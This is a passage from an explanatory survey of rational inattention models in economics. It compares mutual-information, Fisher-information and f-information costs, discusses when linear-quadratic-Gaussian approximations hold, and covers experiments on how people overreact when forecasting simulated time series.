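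The consequences are clearest when the loss has a jump. Suppose the occupant only has to say whether the room is above or below 20 degrees, and both answers are equally likely to be right. A wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, and each nat of information adds 0.5. The formula for f(m|x) depends on the temperature only through the losses of the two answers, so the occupant answers correctly 88% of the time whether the room is 5 degrees too warm or a thousandth of a degree too warm. At 20 degrees the probability of saying "above" jumps from 12% to 88%, whereas in perceptual experiments such probabilities change smoothly.

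Hébert and Woodford replace mutual information with a cost that depends on which states are similar. The modeller groups similar states into neighbourhoods, and a signal costs more the better it separates states within the same neighbourhood. Mutual information is the special case with a single neighbourhood containing every state. When the states lie along a line and the neighbourhoods are very small, the cost becomes the average Fisher information, which measures how sharply the signal's distribution changes when the state changes slightly. Telling 19.99 from 20.01 then has a high cost, so the probability of saying "above" rises gradually.

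The choice of information cost can also affect how many equilibria a model has. In a model of a bank run, each depositor's best choice switches at a threshold. If the cost is based on mutual information, depositors can coordinate on many different thresholds, so the model does not predict when a run will start. The Fisher information cost leads to a single equilibrium.

For a Gaussian target and quadratic loss, the best signal is still Gaussian under the Fisher information cost, but the agent buys a different amount of it. The cost is proportional to the signal's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its noise. Under mutual information it grows only with the logarithm of precision. Suppose that squared errors have weight w in the loss and the target's variance is 1. With mutual information, the remaining error is κ/(2w). With a price c per unit of precision it is √(c/w). Setting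 κ = 0.5 and c = 0.0625 gives the same error when w = 1:

| Weight on errors | Error, mutual information | Error, cost linear in precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 (buys nothing) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

An agent with a Fisher information cost responds less to a change in the stakes than one with a mutual information cost. The two costs also depend differently on prior knowledge. A reading from the office thermometer provides 0.53 nats in the first hour but only 0.35 once the filter has settled, because the occupant already knows more by then. The reading's mutual information cost therefore falls, while its Fisher information cost stays the same.

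When there are several quantities, the choice of information cost may even affect which ones the agent observes. If only one office matters to the occupant, the best signal under mutual information is about that office alone, while the best signal under the Fisher information cost also includes the temperatures of correlated offices. For example, if the temperatures of two neighbouring offices each have a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, the best weak signal under the Fisher information cost gives the neighbour's temperature 0.6 times the weight of the office that matters.

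Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality*, propose a larger family of costs, called *f-information*. The agent's action probabilities at each state are compared with a single reference distribution r, and the cost measures how far they are from it, with r chosen to make the cost as small as possible. In the simplest version, the cost is the average over states of

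Σ r(m) φ( f(m|x) / r(m) )

where φ is a convex function that is zero at 1. Taking φ(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives mutual information. For the tracking problem, their general optimality condition becomes

f(m|x) = r(m) J( ν(x) − (x − m)²/κ )

where ν(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and J is an increasing function that depends on φ. For mutual information J is the exponential. For φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2, J is a straight line that stops at zero, so the agent never takes an action that is far enough from the target.

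An exponential J turns the added term ν(x) into a factor that one can divide out, and this step made the target a blurred copy of the actions. With any other J the step fails, so the proofs of discreteness no longer apply, although the best actions may still be discrete. The Gaussian solution also requires an exponential J. If the actions are Gaussian at every temperature and r is Gaussian too, the ratio of their densities is the exponential of a quadratic, which no other J can produce. In this simplest version of f-information, linear rules with Gaussian noise are therefore optimal only for mutual information.

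Discreteness also depends on letting the agent drop an action without penalty. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) studies an information cost that measures choices partly against a reference distribution the agent cannot change. For a finite menu, the best agent then uses every option in every state, however small this part of the cost is. If this part is zero, some options can again go unused. The probabilities of the extra options can be tiny, so in practice behaviour may look the same with or without this part of the cost.

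There are still good reasons to keep mutual information. Bloedel and colleagues attribute its popularity largely to its tractability, and note that no other information cost in the literature gives predictions with as simple a structure. Mutual information also has a concrete meaning for an engineer sending data over a real link, though that argument is weaker for people and animals. However, Bloedel and colleagues note that mutual information cannot explain, except in special cases, why anyone would choose a test that sometimes comes back inconclusive.

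### When a quadratic approximation is safe

Economists often replace a complicated problem with an LQG one before adding a limit on information. This simplification is safe for some questions but not for others.

The approximation usually gives a good estimate of the loss. In the example with the uniform target, always reporting 0 has a loss of 0.333. A linear rule with Gaussian noise has a total loss of about 0.322, including the price of information, and the best rule with two actions has 0.316. The linear rule is within 2% of the optimum, but the two-action rule improves on always reporting 0 by about 1.5 times as much. Matějka and Sims also found in their computations that the loss is very flat near the optimum. One of their solutions was visibly lopsided although the problem was symmetric, and correcting it improved the objective only in the seventh decimal place.

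The Gaussian formula also gives a fair estimate of the information needed. For a given variance, a Gaussian target needs the most bits, and the Shannon lower bound limits how many fewer any other target can need. For a uniform target, the difference is at most about a quarter of a bit at any level of error. Koch (2015) proves in *The Shannon Lower Bound is Asymptotically Tight* that the bound becomes exact as the permitted error shrinks, if the target has finite differential entropy and its integer part has finite entropy. When information is lightly penalised, the error is small, so one can calculate the number of bits accurately without knowing the distribution of the best actions.

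The linear Gaussian approximation cannot explain repeated choices, even when its loss is almost exactly right. An agent that follows a linear Gaussian rule never takes exactly the same action twice, while the best agent may take only three actions in total.

The loss must also be close to quadratic over the errors the agent makes, and a heavy penalty on information makes those errors large. If the true loss is error² + 0.1 × error⁴ and the error is Gaussian with variance 0.25, the quadratic part is 0.25 on average, which understates the expected loss by 0.019, or 7.5% of the quadratic part. With a variance of 1, the understatement is 30%.

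When actions change the state, a modeller can also go wrong by separately approximating the objective with a quadratic function and the dynamics with a linear one. Miao and Zhang show that this leaves out the curvature of the dynamics, which affects the best response even to small disturbances. They instead add the dynamics to the objective, weighted by the value of an extra unit of each state variable in the steady state, and then approximate the sum. The resulting rule agrees with the one from linearising the original problem's optimality conditions. The method still assumes Gaussian uncertainty, so it cannot detect when optimal actions are discrete.

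## How well the model describes people

Experimenters can generate a series from a linear Gaussian model, show it to people and compare their forecasts with the best possible forecasts. In these experiments, people's forecasts follow the latest value too closely, especially when it carries no information about the next one.

### Forecasting a simulated series

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, recruited 207 people online and gave each a random series that follows x(t+1) = a x(t) + w(t), like the room with the heating off and a perfect thermometer. The disturbances had a standard deviation of 20, and the persistence a took one of six values. Each person saw 40 past values, then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds, seeing one new value after each round. Payment fell as the absolute error grew, up to a cut-off, but for a Gaussian series the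 best forecast is the same as under squared error.

Since the average of the series is zero, the best forecast of the next value is a times the latest one. Afrouzi and colleagues therefore measured how much people's forecasts rose for each unit of the latest value:

| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 |
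| 1 | 0.99 |

In the top row the series is pure noise, so the best forecast is always zero, but people moved their forecasts by almost half of each new value. Lack of data does not explain this, because a least-squares fit to the values each person had seen would have forecast almost as well as the true rule. The gap between people's forecasts and that fit also changed little over the 40 rounds. In an experiment with 204 MIT students, the half who were told the process's equation, but not its constants, made forecasts just as biased as those of the other half.

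Drawing attention away from the latest value reduced overreaction. It fell when the screen showed a red line at zero, and when people had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before each forecast.

Several standard theories do not fit this pattern. Fixed rules of thumb, such as extending the recent trend, give nearly the same implied persistence for every series, which is far too high for the noisy ones. In *diagnostic expectations*, a theory based on the psychology of stereotypes, people exaggerate whatever the news implies about the future. News about a series that is pure noise implies nothing about its future, so the theory predicts no overreaction for the series where the data show the most overreaction. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) propose a "smooth" version of the theory in which people overreact more to weak signals and at long horizons.

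Afrouzi and colleagues asked other participants for forecasts five and ten steps ahead, and found that overreaction was stronger at long horizons. If people simply overestimated a, their overreaction should instead fade in forecasts further ahead. For example, someone who mistook a persistence of 0.2 for 0.62 would give the latest value a weight of 0.62^5 = 0.09 when forecasting five steps ahead.

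### A poor memory for the average

Suppose instead that people use the right a but are unsure of the long-run average μ. Their forecast h steps ahead is a^h times the latest value plus (1 − a^h) times their estimate of μ. If that estimate rises by β for each unit of the latest value, the forecast rises by

a^h + (1 − a^h)β

For one-step forecasts, the table above gives a β between 0.45 and 0.63 at every persistence below 1. People seem to shift their estimate of the average by about half of the latest value, whatever the series. This shift affects forecasts most when a is small or h is large, because the forecast then depends mostly on the average.

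Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2020), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, derive such a shifting average from a limit on memory. Their forecaster knows a and the size of the disturbances but not μ, which is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance Ω. The forecaster sees the current value exactly but has only a noisy memory of everything earlier. This memory can hold at most B bits about what the forecaster knew one step before. Unlike in the model of Wen and colleagues, the cap does not cover the newest reading.

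When a = 0, only the current estimate of μ is worth remembering. Take a series with variance 1, and let Σ be the variance of the forecaster's belief about μ just before a new value arrives. Afterwards it is Σ/(Σ + 1), by the usual rule for combining a prediction with a reading. The memory then keeps a share λ = 1 − 2^(−2B) of the estimate and adds noise, just as for the occupant with limited memory. Before the next value arrives, the variance is therefore

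(1 − λ)Ω + λΣ/(Σ + 1)

If Ω is also 1, this settles where Σ² = 1 − λ, so Σ = 2^(−B). The weight on each new value is then 1/(1 + 2^B):

| Bits of memory | Weight on the newest value | Weight of each value relative to the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 |

In this example the middle column is also the long-run variance of the belief about μ. With unlimited memory, the variance falls towards zero and new values eventually stop affecting the belief. With one bit, it is 0.50 after the first value, then 0.38 and 0.35, and it never falls below 0.33, so the forecaster never stops reacting to noise even though μ is constant. This is one of the test worlds Kumar and colleagues wanted, in which an agent with unlimited memory would finish learning and a limited one would not.

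The model's forecaster makes systematic errors but cannot do better, because its rule is already the best one for the memory it has. This answers Muth's 1961 objection to theories of biased forecasting, that people would eventually notice their systematic errors and correct them.

When a is above zero, the forecaster needs the previous value as well as the estimate of μ. One number can still do the job. With unlimited memory and a gain k, the new estimate of the average is

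μ̂(t+1) = [1 − k(1 − a)] μ̂(t) − ka y(t) + k y(t+1)

so the only thing needed from the past is one weighted combination of μ̂(t) and y(t). The weight on y(t) is negative because the forecaster has to subtract what the last value contributed to the new one. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues prove that a single number remains best under a memory limit, however mild the limit is.

With the memory cap and Ω set to match the one-step forecasts in the experiments, the model's predictions of forecasts two, five and ten steps ahead were close to the data. However, the data cannot determine the two constants separately. In the pure-noise series, the observed response of 0.45 fits a forecaster with 0.3 bits of memory if Ω equals the variance of the series, and one with 2.3 bits if Ω is ten times as large. The experiments therefore support the form of the model but do not measure how much people remember.

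### People who know the average

If uncertainty about μ causes overreaction, people who know μ should not overreact. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025, *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*) gave 124 students in Osaka the exact equation for the series, including all its constants. The students had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin. The series had an average of 75 and disturbances with a standard deviation of 3, and its persistence was either 0 or 0.6. In each of 40 rounds, the students forecast the current value, which they could not yet see, and the next one. A graph and a table showed the previous 40 values.

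Half the students also received a private signal, equal to the current value plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. This is a Kalman filtering problem in which the agent learns the true state after every round. The best estimate is halfway between the prediction and the signal.

Duffy and colleagues measured how a student's revision of a forecast predicted its error. A negative slope means overreaction, since forecasts that rose turned out too high. They also measured how much the forecast for the next round rose with the forecast for the current one, which should equal the true persistence.

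| | Slope of error on revision | Implied persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, a = 0 | −0.31 | 0.54 |
| Signal, a = 0.6 | −0.32 | 0.68 |
| No signal, a = 0 | −0.68 | 0.64 |
| No signal, a = 0.6 | −0.38 | 0.76 |

With no signal and a = 0, the right forecast is 75 in every round, which students could work out from the instructions. Yet the implied persistence was above zero for 29 of the 30 students in the analysis. Duffy and colleagues conclude that most people overestimate persistence. They attribute overreaction to this mistake, alone or combined with too much trust in the signal, in 80% of the students who overreacted, and to too much trust alone in 13%.

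The result is hard to reconcile with the memory model, in which a forecaster who knows μ does not overreact. The two are consistent only if the students ignored the formula and judged the average from the graph.

Neither measure shows clearly what the students believed. Afrouzi and colleagues warn that random slips in a forecast are enough to make the error-revision slope negative. In the task with no signal and a = 0, a student who always answered 75 plus an independent slip would have a slope of −0.5. Independent slips would not make the two forecasts rise and fall together, but a student who correctly believed that a = 0 and kept changing their mind about the average would give the same forecast for both rounds, for an implied persistence of 1. Long-range forecasts could distinguish this from overestimated persistence, as they did for Afrouzi and colleagues, but the Osaka students forecast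 only one round ahead.

### Sluggish averages of jumpy forecasts

With private signals, the Osaka students' average forecast underreacted, even though individual students overreacted. Suppose a student in the a = 0 task expects 75 before each round, then moves a share g of the way to the signal. The slope of error on revision is then 1/(2g) − 1, so a slope of −0.31 corresponds to a g of 0.73, which puts more weight on the signal than the ideal 0.5. When the true value rises by one unit, the errors in the students' private signals cancel out in the average forecast, which rises by only 0.73.

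Professional forecasts of the economy show a similar split between individual and average forecasts. In survey data on American macroeconomic forecasts, Afrouzi and colleagues also found more individual overreaction for the less persistent series. Analysts who forecast company sales mostly underreact, but they too move towards overreaction when sales growth is less persistent. These data are harder to interpret than experiments, because researchers know neither the true process nor what the forecasters had seen. Sung (2021) argues that a model of professional forecasters needs noise in both taking in new information and remembering old information.

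### Adjusting in jumps

A linear Gaussian agent changes its estimate with every new observation, even when its memory or information intake is limited. *Discrete adjustment to a changing environment* (Khaw, Stevens and Woodford, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which people instead left their answers unchanged through several new pieces of information and then changed them in a jump. Their answers were partly random even given the information they had, and they favoured round numbers.

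An obvious explanation is that changing an answer takes effort. Suppose that the office occupant incurs a loss of 1 for every change of the reported temperature and looks only one hour ahead. A report that differs from the Kalman estimate by d degrees adds d² to the expected loss, so the occupant changes it only when d exceeds 1. Under this rule, which economists call an Ss rule, every change is larger than one degree. Khaw and colleagues' subjects made small changes as well as large ones, which counts against a fixed effort per change. If the effort varied from moment to moment, however, people would make small changes whenever it was low, so the finding does not rule out effort as the explanation.

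Shop prices provide a sharper test. Matějka and Sims point out that in some markets, such as grocery stores, a price stays fixed for weeks, jumps, and later returns to exactly its old value, moving among a few levels. An adjustment cost explains why the price stays fixed but not why it returns, because a shop that has decided to incur the cost should choose whatever price suits the new conditions. The discrete actions of agents with limited information fit this pattern better, since such an agent uses only a few prices. Filip Matějka simulated a seller with random costs and limited attention, and the resulting price paths shared many features of real ones.

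Price data do not show whose attention is limited, though. In another of Matějka's models, a fully informed seller finds it profitable to use only a few prices because its customers have limited attention. Repeated prices could also come from a liking for round numbers or a habit of alternating between a regular price and a sale price.

The reason prices are sticky matters for policy. If changing prices is costly, high inflation is harmful partly because it forces firms to change them often. If prices stay fixed because attention is limited, changing them costs nothing, but people have to devote more attention to prices when inflation is high, a loss that standard models leave out. In that case, price stickiness would also vary with the economy, just as perceptual noise varies under a cap on information intake.

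### Memory or intake?

The jumps are evidence against linear Gaussian behaviour, but they do not show which limit causes them, because a cap on either memory or intake can lead to discrete actions when the target is not Gaussian. The forecasting experiments are more informative. For a series with a = 0.8, people's forecasts had an implied persistence of 0.91, so they overreacted. An agent who knows the average and takes in half a bit an hour would underreact, with an implied persistence of 0.59, because its estimate follows only part of each movement. Wen and colleagues' agent with one bit of memory would also underreact, with an implied persistence of 0.60.

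In the model of Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues, limited memory causes overreaction only because the forecaster has to learn the average and sees the latest value perfectly. A forecaster with perfect memory but a limit on information intake would eventually learn the average, and the overreaction would disappear. Overreaction fell little with experience over the 40 rounds, which favours the memory limit.

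Under the memory model, someone who sees the whole series at once and can read it accurately should forecast perfectly, while someone who sees one value at a time should give recent values too much weight. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which recent evidence had more influence when people updated their answer after every item than when they answered only once at the end. This suggests that memories lose precision each time a person retrieves and revises them, rather than simply with time.

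But these experiments may not be measuring memory. The Osaka students had the past values on the screen, so forgetting cannot explain why they did not use them. In Afrouzi and colleagues' broader model, the latest value comes to mind without effort, but using any earlier information takes effort, whether it comes from memory or from a chart. Their clicking experiment fits this model, because making people look at an old value reduced the bias. The evidence supports a limit on using the past more strongly than a limit on seeing the present, but it does not show whether people have forgotten the past or just fail to consult it.
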